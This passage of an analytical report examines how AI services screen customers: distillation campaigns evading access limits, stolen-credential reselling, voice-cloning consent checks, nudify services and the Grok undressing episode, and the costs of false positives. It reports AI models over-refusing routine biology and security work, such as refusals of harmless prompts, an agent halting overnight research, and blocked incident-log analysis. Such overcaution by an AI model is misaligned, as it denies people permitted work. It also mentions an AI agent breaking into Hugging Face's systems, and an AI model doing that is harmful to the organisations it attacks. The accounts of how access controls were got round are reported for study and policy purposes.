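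Anthropic's account describes its evidence without reproducing it, so readers have to take the attribution largely on trust. The company also has something to gain, because it competes with these laboratories and presents the campaigns as a reason for the export controls it already supported.

Other organisations, however, have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that Google described similar attempts to copy Gemini. In a joint advisory on distillation in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

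This makes it more likely that large-scale copying took place, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own evidence. Some of the advisory's details are also questionable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

The agencies describe several ways to access the models, including direct accounts, cloud providers and aggregators that automatically obscure information about their users. They also describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". Hiding users' details protects honest customers' privacy but makes it harder to link accounts belonging to the same person. The agencies therefore recommend that developers, cloud companies and aggregators compare their observations, because each may see only a small part of a campaign.

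They also advise developers who suspect copying to alter answers subtly so that they are less useful for training. This recommendation is more troubling because an honest customer whom the software flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, and so could not appeal. An open refusal is better because the customer can at least dispute it.

Some of the accused companies can also buy American AI legally. According to 台灣產經新聞網, the Financial Times found in July that OpenAI and Google served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export controls blocked a few of the most capable models but did not stop Chinese-owned companies from buying advanced AI in general. OpenAI said it forbade access from inside China but allowed some Chinese-owned companies to use its services from permitted countries.

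Anthropic's ownership rule bars the same subsidiaries from official access to Claude, so any use they make of it comes through false accounts or resellers. OpenAI and Google accept the risk of serving these companies, but they know which accounts the companies hold, so they can trace unusual activity more easily. No public evidence shows which policy leads to less copying.

### Microsoft's case over stolen credentials

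Stolen login details let a thief use a real customer's account instead of opening a false one. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over this kind of theft. Masada announced the case in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* when the court unsealed it the following month. Microsoft alleged that a foreign group had used customers' exposed credentials to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's, and had resold the access. Buyers used it to make abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

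The account holders were the victims, so checking them more carefully would not have prevented this misuse. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group responsible, which the company calls Storm-2139, into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who produced the images.

After discovering the abuse, Microsoft cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. The court also allowed the company to seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One sender claimed that a related service had more than 3,500 users. Some people in the group's channels posted the lawyers' personal details.

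In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries. The allegations come from a civil complaint. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, mentions no arrest or conviction in this case.

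Even so, the lawsuit achieved things that closing accounts could not. When an account is closed, a reseller loses one source of supply, which it may soon replace. The seizure took away the site the group did business through, gave Microsoft a way to gather evidence about the people behind it, and made members afraid of one another. Few AI services could do the same, since Microsoft has a dedicated legal and investigative unit with nearly two decades of experience.

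The Storm-2139 case is the only one on Microsoft's list about stolen keys to AI services. Two later cases involve AI in other ways. RaccoonO365 sold kits for stealing Microsoft 365 passwords and added an AI-powered service, and RedVDS rented virtual computers to fraudsters who used AI to find targets and impersonate people. The shortage of court cases is poor evidence that theft of AI credentials is rare, because a company can replace a stolen key without telling the public. In September 2026, Anthropic mentioned stolen business credentials in its account of recent misuse.

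An older case on the list provides a rare measurement of a seizure's effect. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell to other criminals. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, a large effect for action against one seller, but it does not say how long the reduction lasted.

### Which checks failed and what exposed the misuse

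| Case | What failed to stop it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow APIs | Regional limits and bans on resale | Addresses in published research code |
| February copying campaigns | Sign-up checks, regional limits and checks on single requests | Patterns across many accounts, request metadata and other companies' evidence |
| Storm-2139 | Customers' logins and the service's image safeguards | Microsoft's investigation, followed by evidence from the lawsuit |

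The checks that failed mostly looked at one account or one request at a time. The investigators who uncovered the misuse compared many accounts or combined evidence from several places. That is a strong reason for AI services to spend money on linking related accounts and exchanging technical details with competitors, even if it leaves less for examining each new customer.

Identity checks could still make false accounts much harder to create in bulk. A reseller would struggle to find 24,000 people willing to show their passports, although a single malicious person usually has a genuine one. Anthropic began checking some users' identity in April 2026, after the February accusations and shortly before the campaign it attributed to Alibaba. The continued copying does not show that the checks were useless, because Anthropic has not said how many of the later accounts were checked.

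An identity check doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the key belongs to a customer who has already passed the check. Limiting how long a key works is more effective. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a leaked key should stop working within a week. A business could apply the same rule to all its AI accounts, though it would have to update its software more often.

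The copying campaigns were also easier to find than many other kinds of misuse would be, because training a model takes a huge number of answers. Someone who buys access from a reseller to ask a few questions about a pathogen would leave almost no pattern in the reseller's traffic. These disclosures include no such case, but the methods that exposed the copying would probably have missed one.

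## Screening at image, voice and video services

An AI service that copies voices can harm people who have never used it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a New York grandparent who got a call asking for $5,000 after a car accident. A bank teller warned that it was a scam, but the grandparent was sure the voice was the grandson's. When a scammer uses AI for such a call, the scammer is the service's customer, and the people harmed are the grandson whose voice is copied and the grandparent who is asked for money.

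Screening customers and requests does little to stop a scammer from cloning someone's voice. The scammer may have a genuine passport, and a request to copy a voice looks the same whether or not its owner agreed. Services that imitate real people therefore also need to check that the person whose voice or face the customer wants to use has consented.

### Checking that a speaker agreed

The simplest consent check is a box that customers tick to declare that they have the right to use the recording. Ticking it takes a second, whether the customer is honest or a scammer.

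A stronger check requires the speaker to read a sentence aloud before the service copies their voice. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, describes a sentence that records consent to a specific use and contains enough different sounds to build the copy from. This makes an old recording of the speaker less useful to an impostor. Hugging Face acknowledges that the design is not foolproof and suggests that later versions could also check that the voice belongs to the intended speaker.

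The speaker doesn't have to be the customer. An audiobook publisher, for example, could ask a narrator to read the sentence. But the check would exclude some people with a good reason to use the service, such as a patient who can no longer speak and wants to recreate their voice from old recordings. A service would have to consider such cases individually.

Companies can also refuse to copy certain voices. ElevenLabs, a voice company, says in *Safety* that it blocks copies of celebrities and other high-risk voices, vets customers when they sign up, and requires technical verification for its professional cloning tool. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary election, a political consultant used ElevenLabs to imitate President Biden in calls that discouraged people from voting. A list of blocked voices works without proof of consent, but it protects only the people on it, so it would not stop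 a phone scammer from imitating someone's grandson.

Consumer Reports, the nonprofit where Brookman works, also recommends that companies collect customers' credit card details so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio, add a watermark (a signal that identifies the audio as AI-generated), and block phrases that scammers often use. Blocking phrases could also affect legitimate customers, since a bank might need the same phrases for a recording that teaches its customers to recognise fraud.

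For riskier work, Consumer Reports suggests that companies supervise the cloning themselves and sign a contract that settles who is liable for misuse. This would suit a film studio that wants to dub an actor into five languages, but it would probably cost too much for an app that charges a few dollars a month.

### The 2025 test of voice-cloning companies

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) tested how six companies applied such checks. The researchers chose companies that offered free or cheap tools and had a range of safeguards, then tried to copy a colleague's voice from publicly available audio.

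They easily succeeded with four of the six companies, which asked customers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to copy the voice. The other two required the customer to speak a specific phrase first.

Four companies also let customers create an account and copy a voice with only a name, an email address or both. Three of them were among the four that did not check for the speaker's consent, and the other did check. The remaining company without a consent check asked customers for more information.

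Even the two companies with a consent check may have been easy to deceive. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reported that five of the six companies had safeguards that were easy to bypass, so at least one of these two did.

The sample was small and deliberately varied, so the results don't show what share of all voice companies check consent. But as in the shell-company and DNA tests, a scammer could easily find a company that didn't check.

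According to Biometric Update, one of the four companies replied that it already screened customers, verified voices and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. These measures did not stop the researchers from copying the voice of their colleague, an ordinary employee.

### Changes since the test

There is little evidence of improvement. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate another of the four companies (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes tests that it and law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran on the company's free and paid products.

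The testers needed only an email address to open an account. They copied the voices of a private person and a public figure, and the service read known scam messages in those voices. The company had a step in which the speaker reads a script, but the complaint calls this step deceptive because it does not establish consent. In practice, the company still relied on a ticked box 16 months after the Consumer Reports test.

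These are one side's allegations about one company, and other companies may have improved more. But the company had known about the problem since at least March 2025, so public criticism alone evidently did not make it check consent properly.

US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to four voice companies in April 2026, including three from the Consumer Reports test. According to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*, she asked how the companies verify consent, whether they can tell when someone has successfully copied a blocked voice, how many rule-breakers they have caught, and whether banned users can return under new accounts. The last two answers would be especially useful, because a safety page that lists measures does not show how often they work.

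Hassan also cited an FBI figure of $893 million in reported losses to AI-related scams in 2025. That total includes scams that did not use copied voices and leaves out losses that victims never reported.

### Filters for photographs and video

An image service has to check the upload, the instruction and the finished image. A filter that only checks uploads for nudity would miss someone who uploads an ordinary photograph of a fully dressed classmate and asks for a sexual image of her.

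Such filters can stop at least the most blatant abuse. *Dangerous by Design*, an April 2026 report by the US watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a nude video when the group first tested it but refused a similar request in March. Its developer said it had been adding outside moderation tools, including one from OpenAI, to review what users submit, and was also checking the results.

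The app still showed the woman in a bikini. The Tech Transparency Project considered this a breach of Google's rule against apps that degrade or objectify people. The developer of a different app replied that swimwear is not sexual content "under any standard definition". Both positions have some merit because the image alone does not show whether the edit is degrading. A person may want to see how they would look in a swimsuit, but the same edit to a colleague's photograph could be used to humiliate her.

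A service could settle many such cases by comparing the face in the photograph with a live selfie from the customer. It could require the comparison only when a customer asks to remove or reduce someone's clothing, and refuse the request if the faces don't match. The drawback is that the service would collect more facial data.

Social networks can use a different filter, called hash matching, to stop people from resharing abusive images. Software turns a known image into a digital fingerprint and compares new uploads with it. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommends this for larger and higher-risk services. It helps victims whose images are already circulating, but it cannot detect a newly made image.

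### The Grok episode of January 2026

Grok is xAI's chatbot and is built into the social network X. Users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research charity, found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most appeared between the end of December and 11 January. The count covers requests, so it does not show how many images Grok made.

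After a public outcry, xAI restricted access to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. The paying-user restriction may have made users easier to identify, but it did not address consent. The safeguards seem to have worked. Users posted another 33,000 or so requests in February and 15,000 in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Some of the sexualised images it had made in December were still on X in late March.

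The Tech Transparency Project also found that Grok's own phone apps refused to undress women, but another company's app that used xAI's model produced a topless image in the group's test. The app's developer said he had not known the model could do this, and tightened the app's settings. As with other AI supply chains, a model developer that fixes its own product also has to set rules for businesses that build on its model.

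### Services that sell the misuse

The Grok episode shows that a large company can add effective safeguards within days once it has a reason to. Many smaller services have an incentive not to add them, because their product is sexual images of people who have not consented.

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 websites that let users upload a photograph of a real person and turn it into a sexual image or video. Some were general editing or face-swapping sites without adequate safeguards, but most were promoted specifically for undressing people in photographs. A web traffic company estimated that the sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month. Some charged as little as $1 an image.

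The victims include many children. Lakatos, an investigative researcher, cites a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said someone had made a deepfake nude of them before they turned 18. Surveys can miss cases because victims may not know such an image exists.

The marketing often makes the operators' intent clear. It mentions girls and ex-girlfriends, and the sample images mostly show women. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also studied automated accounts on a messaging app that make such images. A few had terms that required the consent of the person in the photograph, but none appeared to have a way to check for it.

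Advice, public criticism and undercover tests may persuade a careless voice company to improve, but they won't persuade a business whose customers come for the abuse, because a real consent check would turn most of those customers away.

There are fewer operators than websites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of the 181 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator. One site claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions to people who referred customers, at up to 40% of the revenue from those customers. If that is true, the referred customers spent at least $6.5 million.

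*(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), a report for the research company Graphika, also concludes that profit drives the industry. The report followed these services from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that they kept adapting to regulation, public scrutiny and moderation by social networks. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites the report's finding that about 45,000 X accounts, most likely automated or fake, had promoted a single service since April 2025.

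### Pressure from hosts, payment firms and advertisers

These services depend on ordinary companies to keep their sites online, log in their users, collect payments and bring in customers, and any of these companies can refuse to serve them.

| Type of business | What researchers found | Limit on what refusal can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and content delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of the 85 sites that Lakatos studied | A site can move to another provider |
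| Sign-in | 53 of the same 85 sites let users log in with Google | A site can offer another way to log in |
| Card payments | Some sites took cards with help from firms such as PayPal and Coinbase | Many sites also accept cryptocurrency |
| Advertising | Indicator found more than 25,000 ads on Meta's platforms in 2025 | Many visitors already know the address |

Because hosting is concentrated, a few providers could disrupt many of the sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that, of the 181 sites it studied, Cloudflare served 104 and Vercel served 28. If both refused to serve these sites, roughly three-quarters of the 181 would have to find a new provider. The disruption might be brief if other providers accepted them, so the institute recommends that providers act together.

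Hosting companies may reasonably worry about judging what their customers publish, since they could use the same power to take a lawful but unpopular site offline. That worry is weaker when a site openly advertises an illegal service. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue saw no sign that the hosting and payment companies knew what they were supporting. Now that researchers have published the pattern, these companies could search for such customers themselves.

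The logos on a checkout page are not enough to trace a site's payments. The names of Square, Stripe and PayPal appeared on between 20 and 39 of the 181 sites, but the researchers did not verify that the sites could take payments through them. On sites they examined closely, card payments often went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a bank might not learn what its customer had bought. Some sites also accepted a messaging app's own currency, which people buy through the Apple and Google app stores. Those intermediaries and app stores therefore need to check the businesses being paid.

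Advertising rules have had little visible effect. Meta bans ads for these tools and announced action against them in June 2025. The news site Indicator (2025) still found at least 9,156 such ads on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September 2025. In July 2026, the Tech Transparency Project linked thousands more to one of Meta's main advertising partners in China.

About 52% of visits to the ten busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study came from people who went directly to the address. Search engines supplied 25%, links on other websites 16%, and social networks and display ads about 6% together. Removing every link and ad would therefore cut visits by just under half at first. The loss would probably grow, since many people who now go directly must once have found the address somewhere.

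Search engines could make a bigger difference than social networks. Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to these tools on the first page of results. Refusal is possible, since all six leading AI chatbots refused when the researchers asked them for a list of the tools.

### What happened after app stores removed apps

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that the Apple and Google stores carried more than 100 apps that could undress women in photographs. Each company removed more than two dozen. In March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still easily find such apps in both stores.

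For its April report, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for seven terms and tested the top ten results for each term, using AI-generated pictures of fictional women. Of the apps it found, 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could show a woman nude or scantily dressed. The stores listed 31 of the apps as suitable for minors, although Google said an outside body sets its ratings.

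The apps had 483 million downloads between them, but that figure overstates their use for abuse because many also offered ordinary photo editing or face swaps. Apple's and Google's app stores both ran ads for such apps in some search results and suggested search terms that led to more of them. The companies also take a share of subscriptions, so they earn money from apps that break their rules.

Apple removed 15 apps after the April report, and Google removed seven and later said it had suspended many of those identified. In June, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue repeated its March searches and found none. Some apps that stayed had also changed, including two that had produced nude images in January but now produced nothing more revealing than a person in a bikini.

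Repeated outside testing therefore seems to have worked after a single round had failed. It took about five months, and the stores acted mainly after researchers and journalists gave them lists of apps. The June result also covers only apps that appear under obvious search terms. General photo editors that people can misuse are harder to find, and a store would have to test what they do instead of reading their descriptions.

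Removal has worked less well elsewhere. A 2024 Wired investigation found that when the messaging app deleted accounts that made these images, new accounts quickly replaced them. Some websites have shut down, but Indicator found that visits to ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025. App stores have an advantage because they review each app before listing it and most phone users have few alternatives. Anyone can set up a new website, and people with some technical skill can run an open image model without using any of these businesses.

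### Laws aimed at suppliers

Most early laws on sexual deepfakes punished the people who shared them. Creating such an image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has also been an offence in the UK since 6 February 2026.

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, goes further by making it a crime to supply the tools. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images reported as non-consensual. The supply offence suits this market because prosecutors can charge the business that profits from thousands of images without having to find each customer.

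Enforcement will be difficult. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, with registrations in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered solely in one country with transparent ownership. But one of the busiest sites had a company registered in England, which might give British authorities somewhere to start.

Foreign sites can easily ignore the law, as Britain's age-check rule for pornography shows. In April 2026, eight months after the rule took effect, only two of the 163 undressing sites that the researchers could reach from the UK verified that visitors were adults. Another 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults, and the remaining 100 did not ask about age.

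The UK could have more success with the companies that serve these sites. The Online Safety Act requires search engines and social networks to reduce the risk of illegal content, but it does not fully cover app stores. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue wants the government to include them. It also asks whether Ofcom could use its business disruption powers against payment firms, which remains uncertain, especially for cryptocurrency companies. Ofcom and the UK's data protection regulator are both investigating the misuse of Grok.

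In the United States, the complaint about the voice company relies mainly on a general law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It also cites newer laws against unauthorised AI impersonation in Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Washington State. The company's likely defence is Section 230, a federal law that often protects online services from liability for what their users post. The complaint argues that Section 230 does not apply because the company's software creates the audio and the company chose its own safeguards. The company could reply that the customer supplies the recording and writes the words. If the complaint's argument succeeded, voice companies would have a strong financial reason to check consent.

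Congress is also considering the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would set a prison sentence of up to three years for using a digital impersonation to defraud someone. The bill would not require voice companies to check consent, but it would have a government working group develop best practices for preventing such fraud. Another bill, the NO FAKES Act, would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised copies, but Fora Soft (2026), a software company, reports that it stalled after an objection on 30 September 2026.

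## False positives and the burden on legitimate customers

Every check that keeps out malicious customers also stops some honest ones, such as a patient who can no longer speak and cannot read a consent sentence aloud to a voice service. Because malicious customers are rare, even an accurate check can stop far more honest customers than malicious ones.

### Why most flags are wrong

Three numbers determine how far a service should trust a flag. The base rate, p, is the share of customers who are malicious. The detection rate, s, is the share of malicious customers that the check flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of honest customers that it flags. As a share of all customers, the correct flags are therefore sp and the false ones f(1 − p), which gives:

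share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

A hypothetical service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to malicious people. Its screening check flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.5% of the legitimate ones. That is 90 malicious accounts and about 50,000 legitimate ones, so only 0.18% of the flags are correct.

Suppose the service runs the same check on 20,000 applicants to a restricted tier, 20 of whom are malicious. It flags 18 of the malicious applicants and about 100 honest ones, so about 15% of the flags are correct. This share is higher than before because malicious people are 100 times as common among these applicants, not because the check is more accurate.

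If the service banned every ordinary account it flagged, it would ban about 555 honest customers for each malicious one. If it refused every applicant it flagged, it would refuse five or six honest people for each malicious one. That is still too many for automatic refusal, but at 15 minutes a flag, staff could review the applicants' flags in about 30 hours. Reviewing the flags on ordinary accounts would take about 12,500 hours, or seven years of one person's work.

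Even if the check on ordinary accounts caught all 100 malicious customers, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 0.18% to 0.20%. To make half the flags correct, the service would have to reduce false positives to about 9 per million honest customers.

A second check is more realistic. If it cleared 99% of the honest customers whom the first check had flagged, and still flagged 90% of the malicious ones, it would leave 81 correct flags and 500 false ones, so 14% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the second check has to use different evidence, or it will repeat the first one's mistakes.

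Strict checks and human review are easier to justify for customers requesting access to risky capabilities than for ordinary accounts, assuming that malicious people do apply and so make up a larger share of applicants. If they stay away, reviewers mostly inconvenience honest professionals, though the check may still have deterred someone. A flag on an ordinary account justifies only a mild, reversible response, such as using a weaker model for one answer.

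An honest customer's risk of being refused also grows with the number of queries they send. Anthropic's newest published classifier design refuses 0.05% of queries. Those refusals fall mostly on people in a few professions, but if they were spread evenly, a customer who sent 1,000 queries would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal.

### Biologists and security staff

In September 2026, Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models about a laboratory method that removes human cells from a patient's sample before sequencing. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while every other model answered, including the older Claude Opus 5. Quick graded the best answers, from two open-weight models, at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. One question graded by one person shows little about which model is better,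 but the case does show a model refusing to help an expert with routine work.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured such refusals more systematically. Fifteen experts wrote 542 biology prompts, including 144 that they thought a model should always answer. Some of these are plainly harmless, and others ask for general or widely known information about risky subjects. The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Their refusals were concentrated among the prompts on risky subjects, which a cautious developer might dispute are harmless.

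The models that most often refused harmless prompts were also the best at refusing dangerous ones, so some false positives come with caution, but developers can reduce them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of 144 harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous prompts. The earlier refusals of about a fifth of the harmless prompts therefore had no safety benefit that the test could detect.

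Developers knowingly accepted some of the worst false-positive rates. In a small self-published test of Claude Fable 5 at launch, seconds0 found that its safeguards blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, the more dangerous subject. Anthropic had accepted such false positives because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. That was defensible for a short period, but biologists bore the burden of a decision that mostly benefited other people.

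A block can interrupt a long task as well as withhold a single answer. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a researcher who left Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to work overnight before a deadline. It stopped with a message inviting eligible researchers to apply for trusted access. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, so a researcher who works alone cannot apply.

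Security staff face a different difficulty because their work requires them to use attackers' tools and vocabulary. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems in a US competition. The models refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening a system, which means making it more difficult to break into.

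The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements but kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attacks because attackers make them too.

The models in that study date from 2024, so its rates are out of date, but anyone can still claim to have permission. This is a good argument for trusted access programmes, which rely on evidence the service has checked instead of the customer's own statement.

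Complaints continued with newer models. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), security researcher Tim Becker found in April 2026 that Claude Code would not resume several of his sessions. Once a conversation contained something that triggered the filter, even a simple follow-up could fail, and researchers had to start again.

False positives do the most harm during an attack. After an AI agent broke into the systems of the model host Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff instead used an open-weight model on the company's own computers and finished in hours. The company added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards.

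Few victims could do the same. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says running one of the most capable models is unrealistic for most security teams. Cisco sells security products, but the claim is plausible given the cost of the computers. A security team that might need to analyse an attack should apply for trusted access beforehand, since even Anthropic's two-day review for defenders would be slow during a break-in.

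These studies count blocked prompts, but none measures how much work researchers and defenders lose or how many stop using a model.

### Bans that Anthropic reversed

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses. The figures for early 2026 come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and those for late 2025 come from an earlier Anthropic report.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
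|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them.

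The overturned bans suggest a minimum error rate of about 0.4% for early 2026. If the people who never appealed were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. That figure is almost certainly much too high, because innocent people have the most reason to appeal and fraudsters probably opened many of the banned accounts in bulk. The true number lies between the number of overturned bans and 1.2 million, and nobody outside Anthropic can narrow that range.

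Anthropic could better estimate how many bans are mistaken by having staff review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. It could also separate its ban totals by reason. The current totals combine bans for fraud, dangerous requests and breaches of regional rules, so they don't show how many people lost an account after uploading a genuine passport.

Even a careful review may not reveal whether a ban was correct. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had banned accounts linked to biological research that it found worrying. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company withheld the scientists' names partly because it was unsure of their aims. One had asked for help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Anthropic said the scientists had evaded its regional controls and hidden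 the purpose of their work, which justified closing the accounts. Some of them may still have been doing legitimate research.

### Genuine people who fail an identity check

Identity checks can wrongly reject many more people than request filters do. The US General Services Administration (GSA) tested five products that verify identity remotely with a selfie. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reports that the best product rejected 10.5% of genuine users and the worst rejected 53.1%.

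If the hypothetical service used the best of these products for its 20,000 applicants, it would reject about 2,100 honest people on the first attempt, about twenty times the 100 its other check flagged. Letting people try again would help those with a blurred photograph more than those whose face or document the software handles badly.

Some products were less accurate for certain groups. One worked less well for people with darker skin, and another worked better for Asian American and Pacific Islander users than for others. The two most accurate products performed similarly for all groups, so a service can avoid much of this unfairness by choosing its supplier carefully.

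Face-matching software can also accept the wrong person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* finds that software wrongly matches photographs of two different people at rates that vary with age, sex and race, even when the photographs are excellent. People in groups with high rates are easier to impersonate, so a thief who steals one of their passports has a better chance of opening an account in their name.

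The GSA study does not name the products. Persona, which runs Anthropic's identity checks, was not among the companies GSA had said it was considering, so these rates may not apply to Claude users. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the share of genuine customers who fail its identity check. Both companies could publish this figure without helping impostors, and they could compare failure rates by the country that issued the document without asking anyone's race.

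### People the rules exclude

Some people cannot get access even when the software works perfectly. Anthropic, for example, does not accept temporary paper IDs or mobile driving licences, although US agencies now let banks accept mobile licences. A driver whose new licence is in the post may have to wait, and someone whose country issues documents that Persona does not recognise may have no way to pass.

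Trusted access programmes also exclude independent researchers and new firms that cannot meet their conditions. A small company that does qualify spends more time per person on its application than a large one. If the paperwork takes 20 hours, that is 10 hours each for a firm with two testers, but 16 minutes each for a bank with 75. A reusable credential, like the one Sentinel Bio is supporting for scientists, would reduce the repeated work, though the first application would take just as long.

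Country bans exclude the most people. A ban refuses everyone in a country, malicious or honest, so s and f are both 100% and the share of refusals that are correct equals the base rate. If one person in 10,000 there is malicious, the ban refuses 9,999 honest people for each malicious one. A developer that fears governments more than individuals may still think the ban worthwhile, but it should count the exclusion of honest people against the policy.

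*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* extends the point to safeguards on requests. Its author was blocked by them while working on a Lassa fever vaccine, and argues that rules written for the whole world may affect some regions more than others. Lassa fever is mostly a West African disease, so a filter that blocks detailed questions about the virus may delay useful work in countries where people die of it but does little harm elsewhere.

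These exclusions resemble de-risking by banks. They do not appear in any count of false positives, because someone who knows the rules may never apply. A service could estimate how many exclusions there are by asking people who abandon an application why they stopped.

### The privacy objection

A service that collects customers' passports creates a risk that they will leak. When Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, some users worried that it would store their data or use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. Breaches at other companies suggest that the worry about storage is reasonable.

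| Company | What happened | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| AU10TIX | Malware captured an employee's login details in December 2022, and someone posted them online in March 2023. They still worked more than a year later | People who had sent documents to the company, whose clients included TikTok, Uber and X |
| Discord's outside supplier | Hackers obtained about 70,000 government IDs | People appealing against software that had judged them to be possible minors |
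| IDScan.net | A service on the dark web offered 153 million driving licence scans, which investigators reportedly traced to the company | US and Canadian licence holders, mostly from checks in shops and other physical places |

The first case comes from Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached* (2024), and the other two come from Kolas's *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (2026). Both sources criticise laws that require age checks, but the breaches are well documented. IDScan.net has acknowledged that an outsider may have copied customer information, but it has not confirmed the figure of 153 million.

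The Discord case shows how a false positive can cause a second harm. Software had wrongly classified many of these people as minors. They sent in identity documents to correct the mistake, and the documents then leaked. An AI service that invites flagged users to prove their identity creates the same risk for those it flagged by mistake.

AI services and their defenders have three main replies. One is that they keep the documents for only a limited time. Persona must delete a user's ID and selfie within limits that Anthropic sets, but the public help page does not give the period. A short period greatly reduces what a thief can take in a single visit, but it does less against an intruder who keeps access. If a company checks 10,000 people a day and deletes each document after 30 days, it holds 300,000 at a time, but an intruder with access for a year could copy 3.65 million as they arrive.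 The AU10TIX login details worked for more than a year.

Another reply is that an outside company, Persona, holds the documents separately from conversations, so a thief who breaks into Persona does not get a user's chats. But a company that checks identities for many services is a more attractive target, and all three breaches in the table involved specialist suppliers. The separation is also incomplete, because Anthropic can open the records through Persona's system. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement on the same page that it uses the data only to confirm identity.

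The most ambitious response is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. In the EU's age-checking app, for example, the user registers with a government ID or similar credential, and the app can then prove to a website that the user is old enough without giving a name or birth date.

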